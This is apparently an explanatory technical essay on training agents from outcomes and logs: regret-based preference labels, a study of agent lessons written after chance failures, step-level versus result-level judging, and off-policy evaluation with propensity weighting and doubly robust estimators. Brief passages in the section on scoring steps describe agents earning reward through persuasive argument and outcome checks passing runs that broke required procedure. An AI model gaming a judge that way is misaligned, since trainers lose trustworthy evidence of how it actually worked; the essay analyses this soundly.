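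The two scores disagree when chance intervenes. In the prize example, where the gamble pays 300 dollars with 80% probability, the best policy gambles and expects 240:

| Run | Partial return | Negative regret |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble and win | 300 | 0 |
| Gamble and lose | 0 | 0 |
| Take the sure 200 dollars | 200 | −40 |

A rater who compares rewards prefers the sure payment to a lost gamble. A rater who compares choices prefers the gamble either way.

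Knox and colleagues proved that labels based on rewards can fail to identify the best action. In their example, a safe action gives a reward of 0, and a risky one gives either a positive reward or −10, with equal probability. A perfectly consistent rater who compares rewards ranks the positive reward first, 0 second and −10 last. This ranking is the same whether the positive reward is 9 or 11, but the risky action is better on average only if it is 11, so no number of these labels can show which action is better. Inconsistent raters can help, because if they make more mistakes when two rewards are close, their error rate shows how far apart the rewards are.

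The problem gets worse if the result is not an input to the fitted model. Suppose raters prefer whichever choice earned more, and the model's only input is whether the agent gambled. The gamble beats the sure 200 dollars in 80% of comparisons, so the model scores it higher. It would still score the gamble higher if a win paid 210 dollars, although the gamble would then be worth only 168 dollars on average.

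Labels based on regret avoid this error, but they require raters who can recognize the best choice, and they apply only to the odds the raters had in mind. If a trainer mistakes these labels for rewards, the fitted model will favor the gamble even after the odds change, because it has learned how good the choice was under the original odds, not what each result was worth. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this mistake.

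Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted people's preferences better than partial return did, and led to better policies. But they collected those preferences in a delivery game without chance events, so the data cannot show how raters judge a good choice that turns out badly. They suspected that people could judge by the choice or by its result, depending on their training and the question.

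Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues later tested this idea in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025). They first showed raters each run's partial return or regret, and the raters' choices shifted towards whichever measure they saw. Teaching raters to calculate one of the two, with ten people per group, also shifted their choices towards that measure. When the raters then moved to a different game, the training still had a significant effect for partial return but not for regret, possibly because calculating regret had tired them.

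Changing only the question had a smaller effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" shifted choices slightly but significantly towards partial return, while asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect on agreement with regret.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then added chance to the game with tunnels that moved the vehicle to a random location. Entering a tunnel was a good choice far from the goal and a bad one close to it. They compared regret with a third score, the change in expected return. This score adds the rewards received to the change in the value of the vehicle's position, so it includes luck. Neither of two reworded questions significantly increased agreement with its intended score. They meant the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to favor the change in expected return, but it moved raters significantly towards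 regret. With ten people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, but it doesn't support relying on a reworded question to remove luck from labels.

### Lessons written after bad luck

Agents built on language models often learn by writing a short lesson after each run and reading it before later ones. ReasoningBank, one such system, gives the model different instructions after a success and after a failure. After a failure, it tells the model to work out why the run failed and how to prevent this, which assumes that something in the run was at fault.

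In *Lessons from Luck*, Kazuki Nakayashiki tested whether bad luck affects the next decision through these lessons. Each of the study's 256 synthetic worlds had a recurring task, such as exporting sales records, two tools that cost the same, and a log of each tool's past results. In every world, the better tool would still be much the better choice after one more failure. In a sample world, one tool had succeeded in 202 of its last 240 runs and the other in 145 of 240. One more failure would lower the better tool's success rate only from 84.2% to 83.8%.

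The test of each model had four steps:

1. A script supplied a previous run in which an agent had used either the better or the worse tool, and assigned the run a success or a temporary failure.
2. The model wrote a lesson from that run, using ReasoningBank's instructions.
3. A fresh session of the same model received the log, the previous result and one note. The note was the lesson, a lesson written from the opposite result, an irrelevant fact about the task, or an unexplained order to use the worse tool.
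4. That session chose which tool to use first in the next run.

Nakayashiki fixed the analysis in advance and tested 11 models, which gave 90,084 valid answers. After a chance failure of the better tool, models that read the lesson from that failure chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time. The rate was 0.4% with either the irrelevant fact or a lesson written from a success. In all these sessions, the models had the same log and were told about the same failure, so the lesson gave them no new evidence about the tools. The lesson had this effect only alongside a reported failure; when the previous run had succeeded, models given the same lesson chose the worse tool only 0.2% of the time.

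In half of the worlds, the log included a statement that failures were independent, one-off events. Nakayashiki measured how much more the previous result affected the choice with the lesson than with the irrelevant fact. The difference was 4.2 percentage points with the statement and 18.1 without it. Only the smaller effect is clearly an error. Without the statement, a model could reasonably take a recent failure as a sign that the tool was still broken, although the log gave it little reason to.

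The models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool after reading the failure lesson, while GPT-6 Luna did so in 3.1% of cases and Claude Haiku 5.5 in 5.1%. The table shows the other six models, along with the results of two changed instructions:

| Model | Original instruction | With a note on decision quality | Same instruction after success or failure | Irrelevant fact |
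|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| All 11 models | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% | 0.4% |

The note told the writer to judge the decision by what was known beforehand, and to recommend a different action only if the decision had been unsound. The other change used the same neutral instruction after successes and failures, and let the writer say that nothing needed to change. This lowered the rate further on average, but it altered two things at once, so the study cannot show which one helped. Neither change clearly helped Mistral Large 4.

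Some of the harmful lessons contained reasonable advice that the next session misapplied. Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that if one backup tool fails, the agent should try the other in the same run. The next session instead started a new run with the worse tool. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, wrote in one lesson that "One failure is expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)".

Models that resisted a direct order to use the worse tool could still be misled by their own lessons. Kimi K3 never chose the worse tool when the note simply ordered it to, and Grok 4.7 did so in only 4 of 1,024 answers, but both abandoned the better tool in more than a tenth of cases after reading a failure lesson.

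Lessons from lucky successes had almost no effect. When the worse tool had happened to work, models chose it again in 0.4% of runs with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant fact. Nakayashiki suggests that the log may have protected the models because it contradicted any lesson in favor of the worse tool. The study did not test agents without a reliable log, which would lack that protection.

The study covers a single lesson, read once, in an artificial choice between two tools that the models never ran. It did not include a note that repeated the failure without giving advice, so part of the effect may come from reading about the failure twice. No failure in the study was a sign of a lasting change in a tool, so the two changed instructions might also stop an agent from learning that a tool has broken, which would be a serious problem in practice.

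### Scoring steps or results

A trainer can avoid rewarding luck by scoring each step of a run on its merits. The objection is that the reward then depends on what looks sound to the judge, so an agent could earn it with a persuasive argument, which would not change the run's result.

An agent's result can depend on chance in its own sampling, even when nothing in its environment is random. *Divergent Paths* (2026) tested agents on simulated medical cases by keeping everything an agent had found in a run and resampling its final diagnosis ten times. Some runs produced both right and wrong diagnoses. For the weaker agents, the two were about equally likely in a substantial minority of runs. A reward based on one diagnosis would credit or blame the whole investigation for chance in the last step.

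Judging by results also misses faults that do no damage. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated support desk with a fixed refund procedure and put a single fault into each of 300 otherwise correct runs. In 200 of them, the final reply to the customer stayed the same. For example, the agent might refund the right amount without checking that the customer was eligible. A 14-billion-parameter model that read only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often, so it couldn't tell the two apart. When the same model read every step and had instructions to check each one, it flagged all 200 faulty runs and none of 100 correct runs.

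A program that checked the refunds would do better than the judge that read only the reply, but it would still miss a skipped check if the refund amount was correct. Mohammadi also cites work from 2025 and 2026 in which checks of the final database state passed runs that had broken the required procedure or returned nothing.

But in the same experiment, the successful step judge mostly failed to notice when the agent added a false promise to its reply. It caught one of the four invented promises every time, but caught the other three only once in 42 cases. A smaller, 8-billion-parameter model with the same instructions flagged 99% of the faulty runs but also every correct one, so an agent rewarded by it would learn almost nothing about which steps were sound.

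In benchmark tests of web browsing, step judges have trouble detecting unintended side effects, the harm that results are most likely to miss. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested judges on 292 expert-labeled runs by web agents. It used the F1 score, which is high only if a judge finds most of the real cases and raises few false alarms. The language-model judges scored 84–90% at detecting needless repetition, but only 27–34% on unintended side effects.

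Judges can also be too easily persuaded. *Confirmation bias* (2025) found that people who first saw a language model's answer tended to look for reasons to believe it, even in a version of the experiment designed to prevent this. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) had language models judge pairs of math answers, one right and one wrong. When the weaker of two models had given the right answer, the judges often picked it less than 20% of the time. The paper attributes this to stronger models writing more convincingly. If so, training an agent against such a judge would reward convincing writing as well as sound reasoning.

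More runs reduce the effect of luck but not the effect of a judge's bias. If a sound choice succeeds 80% of the time and one that looks more impressive succeeds 70% of the time, about 100 runs of each will give the sound choice the better record with 95% probability. Results are the better signal when runs take little time and compute and a program can check what happened. The steps matter more when there are few runs, or when a violation is unacceptable even if it does no harm that time.

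A trainer who uses step scores can still check them against results by testing whether choices with higher scores succeed more often over many similar cases. If they do not, the judge is rewarding something other than good decisions. Mohammadi's experiment had no chance events and did not train an agent, so it does not show whether a judge that spots skipped checks would also recognise a good gamble.

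### Labels that leave out the result

The most direct remedy is to hide the result from whoever judges the decision. Warnings are a poor substitute. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) found that earlier scores influenced model judges, and that neither a warning nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the effect in the one case tested. Earlier scores differ from results, but a judge may find either hard to ignore after seeing it.

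In a run with many steps, each later step shows the judge how the earlier ones turned out, even if the last line of the record is hidden. The trainer should cut the record at each decision and ask for a verdict before showing the judge what came next. The trainer must also remove the agent's closing summary.

The judge needs the information the agent had when it decided, including the available options, the known odds and how harmful each kind of error would be. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) points out that a choice can be well reasoned given the agent's information and still score badly against results generated under different information. The trainer should save this information when the agent acts, because anyone who reconstructs it later will know what turned out to matter.

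The judge's form should allow the verdict that the decision was sound and nothing needs to change, because asking a judge to explain a failure encourages it to find a fault. A separate field can record the result, which the trainer still needs to estimate how often each action works. A lesson based on many results can then correct those estimates without treating each failure as a mistake. If a tool fails ten times in a row after years of reliable service, that is a reason to check whether the tool has changed.

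Trainers who cannot hide the result from the judge can measure how much it affects the verdict by showing the judge two copies of the same decision, one followed by a success and the other by a failure. As in the earlier comparison of two policies, 59 pairs give a 95% chance of seeing at least one change if the result changes the verdict in 5% of cases. A model judge that samples its answers at random will also change some verdicts by chance, so the trainer should check whether the changes favor the successful copy more often than the failed one. The test set should also include some failures that reveal a real fault, such as a broken tool, because a judge that ignored every result would pass the paired test but miss these faults.

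## What a log of past decisions leaves out, and how to correct for it

Hiding results from a judge helps when the agent makes its own decisions during training. In medicine, lending and many other fields, nobody would let an untrained agent do that, so the trainer starts from a log of past decisions. The trainer usually uses the log to train a model, called a fitted reward, to predict the result from the case and the action, and then picks the action with the highest prediction.

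A reward fitted to the log estimates an action's average result in the cases where the logging policy chose it. The trainer wants the average for the cases where a new policy would choose it, which are often different. The two averages can differ enough to reverse a decision.

### A log that recommends the wrong treatment

Suppose a hospital has records of 2,000 patients with the same disease:

| | Mild cases | Severe cases |
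|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients whom physicians treated | 100 | 900 |
| Survival rate with treatment | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Survival rate without treatment | 0.80 | 0.30 |

Treatment raises survival by ten percentage points in both mild and severe cases. But suppose the physicians could see how ill each patient was and did not record it. Of the 1,000 treated patients, 90 mild and 360 severe cases survived, or 45%. Of the 1,000 untreated patients, 720 mild and 30 severe cases survived, or 75%.

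A model fitted to this log predicts 45% survival with treatment and 75% without it. It would pass an ordinary test on held-out records from the same hospital, because those figures are correct for the patients these physicians treat and for those they leave untreated. The policy that maximises the fitted reward treats nobody, and 55% of patients would survive under it. The physicians achieved 60%, and treating everyone would achieve 65%.

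If $u$ stands for severity, the model learns the left-hand quantity below, and the trainer needs the right-hand one:

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid a] = \sum_u P(u \mid a)\,\mathbb{E}[R \mid u,a] \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}[R \mid do(a)] = \sum_u P(u)\,\mathbb{E}[R \mid u,a]$$

The notation $do(a)$ means setting the action to $a$ regardless of the case. Severe cases make up 90% of the treated patients but only half of all patients, and this difference causes the whole error. Without treatment, the treated group would have had a 0.35 survival rate, compared with 0.75 in the untreated group. This gap of −0.40, plus the true effect of +0.10, gives the −0.30 in the log.

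Real records show the same reversal. Atan, Zame and colleagues (2016), in *Constructing Effective Personalized Policies Using Counterfactual Inference from Biased Data Sets*, cite figures on two treatments for kidney stones. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of 350 patients, and percutaneous nephrolithotomy, a less invasive procedure, succeeded in 83% of another 350. But open surgery did better for both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). Its overall rate was lower because three quarters of its patients had large stones, compared with under a quarter for the less invasive procedure. Weighting each treatment's success rates by the mix of stone sizes in all 700 patients gives about 83% for open surgery and 78% for the less invasive procedure. These adjusted rates may still be biased, since age, weight or kidney function could also have influenced the choice of treatment.

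### Reasons that the log does not record

The hospital's problem is confounding by severity. Gasse, Grasset and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data*, give another example of confounding, from driving. Human drivers see more of the street than a car's camera does, so they may brake for a pedestrian waiting to cross before the pedestrian enters the camera's view. A program trained on the camera's recordings may treat braking as the cause of people appearing in front of the car, and learn to avoid hitting them by never braking.

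They also describe a door with two buttons and a light that is red 60% of the time. Button A opens the door when the light is red, and button B opens it when the light is green. A colorblind agent should press A, which works 60% of the time. Suppose it learns from a log of somebody who can see the light's color and always presses the correct button. Both buttons work every time in that log, so the agent has no reason to prefer A, and if it settles on B it will open the door only 40% of the time.

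This log also lacks coverage, because nobody in it pressed A under a green light. Adding the color of the light to the log would therefore not be enough to show what each button does.

### Actions that the log does not contain

Coverage is the extent to which a log contains the situations and actions that a new policy would produce. If the hospital had treated every severe case and no mild ones, its records would contain no data on how mild cases fare when treated, even if they included severity. A fitted reward model would still give an estimate for treated mild cases, but that estimate would come from the model's assumptions, such as that treatment has the same effect on everybody.

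A log can also mislead when it contains few examples of some actions. *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data* (Strehl, Langford and Kakade, 2010) describes a log in which one action appears a million times and another a hundred times. A model with limited capacity reduces its total error most by accurately predicting the common action's reward, and its prediction for the rare action can be badly wrong. The new policy may then choose the rare action because the model overestimates its reward.

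Most corrections assume that the logging policy had some chance of choosing every relevant action in every situation, and that the log records everything that influenced both the choice and the result. Atan and colleagues acknowledge a standard criticism that the data cannot confirm these assumptions.

### Results that exist only after some decisions

A court finds out whether a defendant would have returned for trial only if the judge releases that defendant. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses bail to illustrate the gaps that arise when the decision determines whether anyone observes the result. Lenders have the same gap for applicants they reject, and physicians for patients they don't test.

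Suppose 1,000 defendants have identical written records. The judge releases the 600 who seem reliable in court, and 10% of them fail to appear. Of the 400 whom the judge detains, 40% would have failed to appear. A model fitted to the outcomes of the released defendants predicts a 10% failure rate for defendants of this kind, but the rate for all 1,000 would be 22%. A court that relied on the model and released everybody would expect 100 failures and get 220.

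Here the judge's impression is an unrecorded confounder. But De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that, with selective labels, standard adjustments for biased samples often fail even when the data include everything the experts saw. One reason is that if judges always detain a certain kind of defendant, there are no results for that kind of defendant to give more weight to.

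Differences between judges can partly make up for the missing outcomes. Suppose a court assigns cases at random to a lenient judge, who releases 90% of defendants, and a strict one, who releases 60%. An evaluator can use a model to remove the riskiest third of the defendants the lenient judge released. The rest make up 60% of that judge's caseload, and the court knows how all of them behaved. If they failed to appear at a lower rate than the defendants the strict judge released, the model chose better at the same release rate, with some help from the lenient judge, who had already detained 10%. The comparison cannot test a policy that releases more people than the lenient judge did.

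In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang used statistical tools designed for this kind of gap to study judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendation. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of those overrides were no better than random. So a decision-maker's unrecorded reasons are not always good, but a trainer still cannot ignore them, because a reason with no predictive value in one judge's cases may be informative in another's.

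### Weighting cases by how likely they were

If the hospital's log does record severity, the trainer can repair the comparison. Propensity weighting counts each case in inverse proportion to the chance that the logging policy would choose the recorded action. For a new policy $\pi$, a logging policy $\mu$ and $n$ logged cases with results $r_i$, the estimate is

$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(a_i \mid s_i)}{\mu(a_i \mid s_i)}\, r_i$$

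This is a form of off-policy evaluation, which means estimating how one policy would perform from data that another policy produced. To evaluate treating everyone, the trainer uses the treated patients. A treated mild case had a propensity of 0.1, so it counts ten times, and a treated severe case had a propensity of 0.9, so it counts 1.11 times. The 90 mild survivors stand for 900 and the 360 severe survivors for 400, which gives 1,300 survivors out of 2,000, a survival rate of 0.65. The same calculation on the untreated patients gives 0.55 for treating no one. Both figures are correct, and treatment now has the higher survival rate.

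The price is precision. When a few cases carry most of the weight, the log is worth fewer patients than it contains. A common measure is the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{(100 \times 10 + 900 \times 1.11)^2}{100 \times 10^2 + 900 \times 1.11^2} \approx 360$$

The log has 2,000 patients, 1,000 of them treated, but an estimate from it of how patients would do if everyone were treated is only as precise as one from roughly 360 treated patients. This loss of precision grows quickly with the number of steps in a run, because the weights from each step are multiplied together. If the old policy chose the new policy's action half the time at each of ten steps, only about one logged run in 1,024 matches the new policy throughout.

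Many logs do not record propensities. Strehl and colleagues estimate them by training a second model to predict the logged action from the case. Small errors in these estimates matter when the true propensity is small. If the trainer puts the chance of treatment in mild cases at 12% when it was 10%, the estimate for treating everyone drops from 0.65 to 0.575.

Strehl and colleagues also put a floor under the propensities, which limits how much any one case can count. This makes the estimate steadier but lowers it for any action that the log rarely contains. They consider the bias mild and reasonable because it steers the new policy away from actions with little evidence, much as pessimism does by design. But the bias can also change the ranking of policies. With a floor of 0.2, no patient counts more than five times, and the standard error for treating everyone falls from 0.046 to 0.024.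 The estimate also falls, to 0.425, which is below the 0.475 for treating nobody, so the wrong policy again ranks first. A trainer who uses a floor should vary it and see whether the ranking changes.

### Combining weights with a fitted reward

Doubly robust estimation starts from the fitted reward's predictions, $\hat r$, and uses the weighted cases only to correct its errors:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\sum_a \pi(a \mid s_i)\,\hat r(s_i,a) + \frac{\pi(a_i \mid s_i)}{\hat\mu(a_i \mid s_i)}\big(r_i - \hat r(s_i,a_i)\big)\right]$$

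With adequate coverage and no hidden confounding, the estimate from a large log is right if either the fitted reward or the estimated propensities $\hat\mu$ are correct. Suppose the fitted reward ignores severity and predicts 0.45 for every treated patient, but the propensities are right. Treated mild cases do 0.45 better than predicted, and treated severe cases do 0.05 worse. After weighting, each group represents 1,000 patients, so the correction is (450 − 50)/2,000 = 0.20, and the estimate is 0.65. Suppose instead that the fitted reward is right but the trainer wrongly sets every propensity to 0.5. The predictions already average 0.65, and their errors average zero in each group, so the estimate stays at 0.65 despite the wrong weights.

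If nobody recorded severity, the fitted reward and the propensities are both wrong. The fitted reward is 0.45, and the propensities are 0.5 for everyone. The average error among treated patients is zero, so the estimate stays at 0.45.

When the log contains the confounder, how much the trainer can conclude depends on the estimator. The table gives approximate standard errors for the 2,000 patients. The last column refers to the difference between treating everyone and treating nobody, whose true value is 0.10.

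| Method | Standard error, treating everyone | Standard error, difference |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity weighting, dividing by the number of cases | 0.046 | 0.058 |
| Propensity weighting, dividing by the sum of the weights | 0.022 | 0.035 |
| Doubly robust, with an accurate fitted reward | 0.018 | 0.029 |
| Randomised trial with 1,000 patients in each group | 0.015 | 0.022 |

On the same records, the estimated benefit of treatment is less than two standard errors from zero with the simplest weights and more than three with the doubly robust method.

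### When the old policy left nothing to chance

Many companies use a fixed rule, such as offering a discount to every customer whose score exceeds a threshold. The propensities are then all 0 or 1, and reweighting the logged outcomes can't reveal how customers who weren't offered the discount would have responded to it.

Sometimes the rule for choosing actions changed over time. Strehl and colleagues show that if a system always chose one action on Monday and another on Tuesday, its log can be treated as if a policy had chosen each action half the time. This works only if the cases on the two days are alike. A hospital that treated nobody before June and everybody afterwards could use this method, unless its patients or the rest of their care also changed in June.

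Even when a rule never changed, the log contains evidence about the action's effect near the rule's threshold. Customers who score just above the threshold differ little from those just below it, but only the first group got the discount. Narita, Okumura and colleagues (2023) generalize this comparison in *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies*. They replace the propensity at each point with the average probability of the action over a small neighborhood. Near a boundary, this average lies between 0 and 1. They then compare the actions near the boundaries and apply the estimated difference to everyone.

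They applied the method to coupon offers at Mercari, an online marketplace that used a fixed rule to decide which customers got one. It predicted that offering coupons to more customers would raise revenue by more than the coupons cost. That prediction assumes a coupon has the same average effect on every kind of customer. Without this assumption, the method measures the effect only for customers near the boundary. A company still needs that measurement if it plans to move the boundary slightly.

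### When the log cannot settle the question

If the hospital's records omit severity, reweighting cannot recover it, but the records still limit what the survival rate under each policy could be. Half of the patients received treatment, and 45% of those survived, or 22.5% of all patients. If everyone had been treated, the other half might all have died or all have survived, so the survival rate is between 22.5% and 72.5%. For treating nobody, the range is 37.5% to 87.5%. These ranges need no assumptions about the physicians' reasons, but they are too wide to choose between the policies.

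Sensitivity bounds narrow the ranges by limiting the strength of hidden confounding. The analyst picks a factor $\Gamma$ and assumes that each patient's true odds of treatment differ by at most that factor from the odds estimated from the log. The hospital treated half of its patients, so the estimated odds are even for everyone. With $\Gamma = 2$, a patient's true chance of treatment lies between one third and two thirds, so each treated patient stands for between 1.5 and 3 patients. Together the 1,000 treated patients must stand for all 2,000. The estimated survival rate is highest when the 550 who died get the lowest weight, 1.5, and stand for 825 deaths. That leaves 1,175 survivors, a survival rate of 0.588.

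| Largest hidden factor $\Gamma$ | Survival, treating everyone | Survival, treating nobody |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no hidden confounding) | 0.450 | 0.750 |
| 2 | 0.338 to 0.588 | 0.625 to 0.813 |
| 3 | 0.300 to 0.633 | 0.500 to 0.833 |
| 9 | 0.250 to 0.694 | 0.417 to 0.861 |
| No limit | 0.225 to 0.725 | 0.375 to 0.875 |

The two ranges first meet at $\Gamma = 2.2$, so the case against treatment holds unless some unrecorded factor more than doubles the odds of treatment. Here severity changes those odds by a factor of nine, so an analyst who assumed that no unrecorded factor was strong enough to matter would be wrong. The bounds are reliable only if the analyst chooses a realistic $\Gamma$. To judge what is realistic, the analyst can check how far the recorded factors shift the odds and ask the people who made the decisions what else they took into account.

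The hospital could find out whether treatment helps by running an experiment that assigns it by lottery, so that severity no longer influences who is treated. With about 130 patients in each group, the treated group would have the higher survival rate with 95% probability, whereas even with a million more ordinary records, treated patients would still have the lower rate. The hospital might limit the lottery to patients whom its physicians are unsure about treating, but the result would then apply only to similar patients.

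The old log can still make a small experiment more precise. Gasse and colleagues fit one model to both sources, with a hidden variable that can influence the action in the log but not in the experiment. They then average over the hidden variable to predict the effect of the agent's own actions. They prove that this gives correct predictions with enough data, and that adding a very large log gives better predictions than the experiment alone. The ranges above suggest why. If a small trial happened to show 80% survival with treatment, the log would rule that figure out. They tested the method only on small artificial problems.

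### Usage logs of language models

Companies that compare language models from usage records face the same confounding. A reader who likes short summaries may choose a model known for brevity and also rate its summaries highly. The model's average rating then depends on both who uses it and how well it writes.

Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, combine three sources: a large usage log, a small experiment that assigns models to users at random, and a simulator that reruns any model on stored inputs. The simulator supplies the text that each model would have written. The experiment shows how users rate a given text when they have not chosen its author. For an input $x$ and a model $a$ that writes output $m$, the expected rating is

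$$q(x,a) = \mathbb{E}_{m \sim a(x)}\big[r^*(x,m)\big], \qquad r^*(x,m) = \mathbb{E}[\text{rating} \mid x,m,\text{experiment}]$$

They prove that the simulator and the experiment are enough to determine this quantity. The log can reduce the estimation error but does not make the comparison valid.

The proof requires that the stored input include everything that affects the output, that the experiment cover the kinds of text the simulator produces, and that the choice of model affect the rating only through the text. The method would fail if users rated a text higher because they saw a famous model's name. It would also fail for a long conversation, because each new message from the user depends on who the user is.

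Jin and Syrgkanis compared six estimators on 48 difficult news articles, with summaries from 20 systems and ratings from a model judge for four invented types of user. Each estimator recommended a system for each new article. The table gives the regret, which is how far the recommended summary scored below the best available one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The pooled estimator fits the log and the experiment together and uses the experimental results to set the log's weight.

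| Logged ratings | Experimental ratings | Log only | Experiment only | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20 | 0.0128 | 0.0170 | 0.0128 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 0.0128 | 0.0121 | 0.0128 |
| 20,000 | 20 | 0.0123 | 0.0140 | 0.0120 |
| 20,000 | 200 | 0.0123 | 0.0118 | 0.0120 |

The log helped when there were only 20 experimental ratings, but with 200, the experiment alone did at least as well as the other two estimators. These differences are small, and some are probably noise, since the experiment-only estimator's regret with 20 ratings was 0.0170 in one set of runs and 0.0140 in the other, even though it never uses the log.

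The log-only estimator also did surprisingly well for a method that ignores confounding, so the bias in this benchmark cannot have been very harmful. Because Jin and Syrgkanis created both the log and the experiment by resampling one pool of rated summaries, their results are weak evidence of how badly a live usage log would mislead a company. Jin and Syrgkanis recommend confirming any deployment decision with a live randomised test.

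A doubly robust correction is worthwhile when the bias it removes outweighs the noise it adds, as their estimates of each system's average score show. The correction used the experimental ratings, whose propensities are known exactly. With 20,000 logged ratings, it reduced the error of the log-only estimates from 0.048 to 0.046 with 100 experimental ratings and to 0.031 with 800. But it raised the error of the experiment-only estimates from 0.109 to 0.250 with 100 ratings. Those estimates had little bias to remove, and the correction made them noisier. With 100 ratings spread over 20 systems, there are only about five per system, and each rating gets a weight of 20.

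In a second benchmark, on software repairs, which estimator did best depended on the reward. An estimator that relied on features such as patch size did well when the reward mostly measured tidiness, but lost its advantage when the reward gave more weight to whether the patch fixed the bug.

### Designing the log in advance

A company that controls its logging policy can choose one that makes later evaluation easier. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, work out which policy gives propensity weighting the smallest error when each result is a success or a failure. If the company knows the policy $\pi$ that it wants to evaluate and the success rate $Q(s,a)$ of each action, the best logging policy is

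$$\mu^*(a \mid s) \propto \pi(a \mid s)\sqrt{Q(s,a)}$$

The first factor favors actions that the new policy will take. The square root favors actions that often succeed, because failures add zero to the estimate whatever their weight, while successes with large weights make the estimate vary more.

Suppose one item succeeds 90% of the time and another 10%. To evaluate a policy that recommends the better item 90% of the time, the company should recommend it 96% of the time while collecting the log. If the policy recommends it only 10% of the time, the company should recommend it 25% of the time. In both cases, the log gives a more precise estimate than running the new policy would, and more of the recommendations succeed. The advantage disappears for a policy that always takes the same action in a given situation, because the best way to evaluate that policy is to run it.

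Companies rarely know this much beforehand, and the best design depends on what they do know:

- A company that knows neither the success rates nor the policies it will evaluate should choose every action equally often, which minimises the worst possible error.
- A company that knows the new policy but not the success rates should log with the new policy.
- A company with several candidate policies should replace $\pi(a \mid s)$ in the formula with the root mean square of the candidates' probabilities.
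- A company with rough estimates of the success rates should first pull them towards their average, by an amount that it can calculate from earlier results.

The hospital could compare treating everyone with treating nobody by using the rule for several candidates. Under that rule, it would treat about 51% of mild cases and 54% of severe ones. With the simplest weights, the standard error for treating everyone would be about 0.020, compared with 0.046 from the existing log, which is the same size.

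Choosing items with equal probability is safe but can waste a lot of data. Douglas and colleagues simulated a catalog of 10,000 items and a new policy that recommends only the best ten. With a log that concentrated on the ten items with the highest estimated success rates, 1,000 observations gave the same accuracy as 100,000 observations of uniformly chosen items. Among 1,000 uniform observations, only about one involves an item that the new policy would recommend, and that observation counts 1,000 times, so the estimated success rate is often exactly 0 or 1.

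The concentrated log suits only one purpose, though, because it contains almost nothing about the other 9,990 items and would not cover a later policy that favored any of them. In the simulations, leaving out unlikely actions often reduced the total error when the log was small, but the bias from doing so does not shrink as the log grows. The theory also covers only single decisions and simple weighting, and Douglas and colleagues leave doubly robust estimates to future work.

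### What to record when the decision is made

Most of these corrections depend on facts that are easy to record at the time but may be impossible to recover later. The clearest example is the propensity, the probability that the policy assigned to the action it chose. A program that chooses at random can store this probability for every available action, along with the version of the policy that produced it. When a person decides, the log should show which options were available, what the software recommended, and whether the person overrode it.

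Recording the reason for the decision is just as important. In the hospital example, a single field for severity would have changed the conclusion from treating nobody to treating everyone. The physician should fill it in before the result is known. The log should also include at least a short note on anything the decision-maker saw that the agent will not see, such as a patient's appearance or a defendant's manner in court.

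The log should mark actions set by a lottery or an experiment, so that analysts can compare those cases with the rest. Suppose the patients in a lottery come from the same population as the other patients. If the survival rate of treated patients is 0.65 in the lottery and 0.45 elsewhere, something unrecorded is influencing the choice of treatment.

A log also needs to record why a result is blank. A defendant who returned to court and one who was in jail the whole time both have no missed hearing on file, but only the first defendant's record is evidence of reliability. Separate codes for "did not happen" and "could not be observed" keep a model from treating the two cases alike.

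For a language model, the record should include the full prompt, any documents the system retrieved, the outputs of any tools it called, the model version and the sampling settings. A developer can then run other models on the same inputs, as Jin and Syrgkanis's method requires.

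## When a fitted reward records the old policy's habits

A log can make the wrong choice look better even if it covers every action and records every confounder. Each logged return includes the effects of the logging policy's later actions, so a good first step looks bad if that policy usually chose badly afterward.

Suppose an agent can choose between two actions. Action Y always yields 4. Action X yields nothing by itself but leads to a second choice, which is worth 10 if the agent gets it right and 0 otherwise. The logging policy got it right 20% of the time, so X averages 2 in the log. A reward fitted to predict the final return from the first action therefore favors Y, even though the best plan is X followed by the right second choice, which yields 10.

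More records would not change these averages. Nor would a lottery that assigned X or Y at random, if the old decision-maker still made the second choice. The figures correctly describe what happens when an agent takes one action and then hands control back to the logging policy. The left-hand formula below gives that quantity, and the right-hand one gives the value of an action when the best choices follow it:

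$$Q^{\mu}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[r + V^{\mu}(s')\big] \qquad\qquad Q^{*}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[r + \max_{a'} Q^{*}(s',a')\Big]$$

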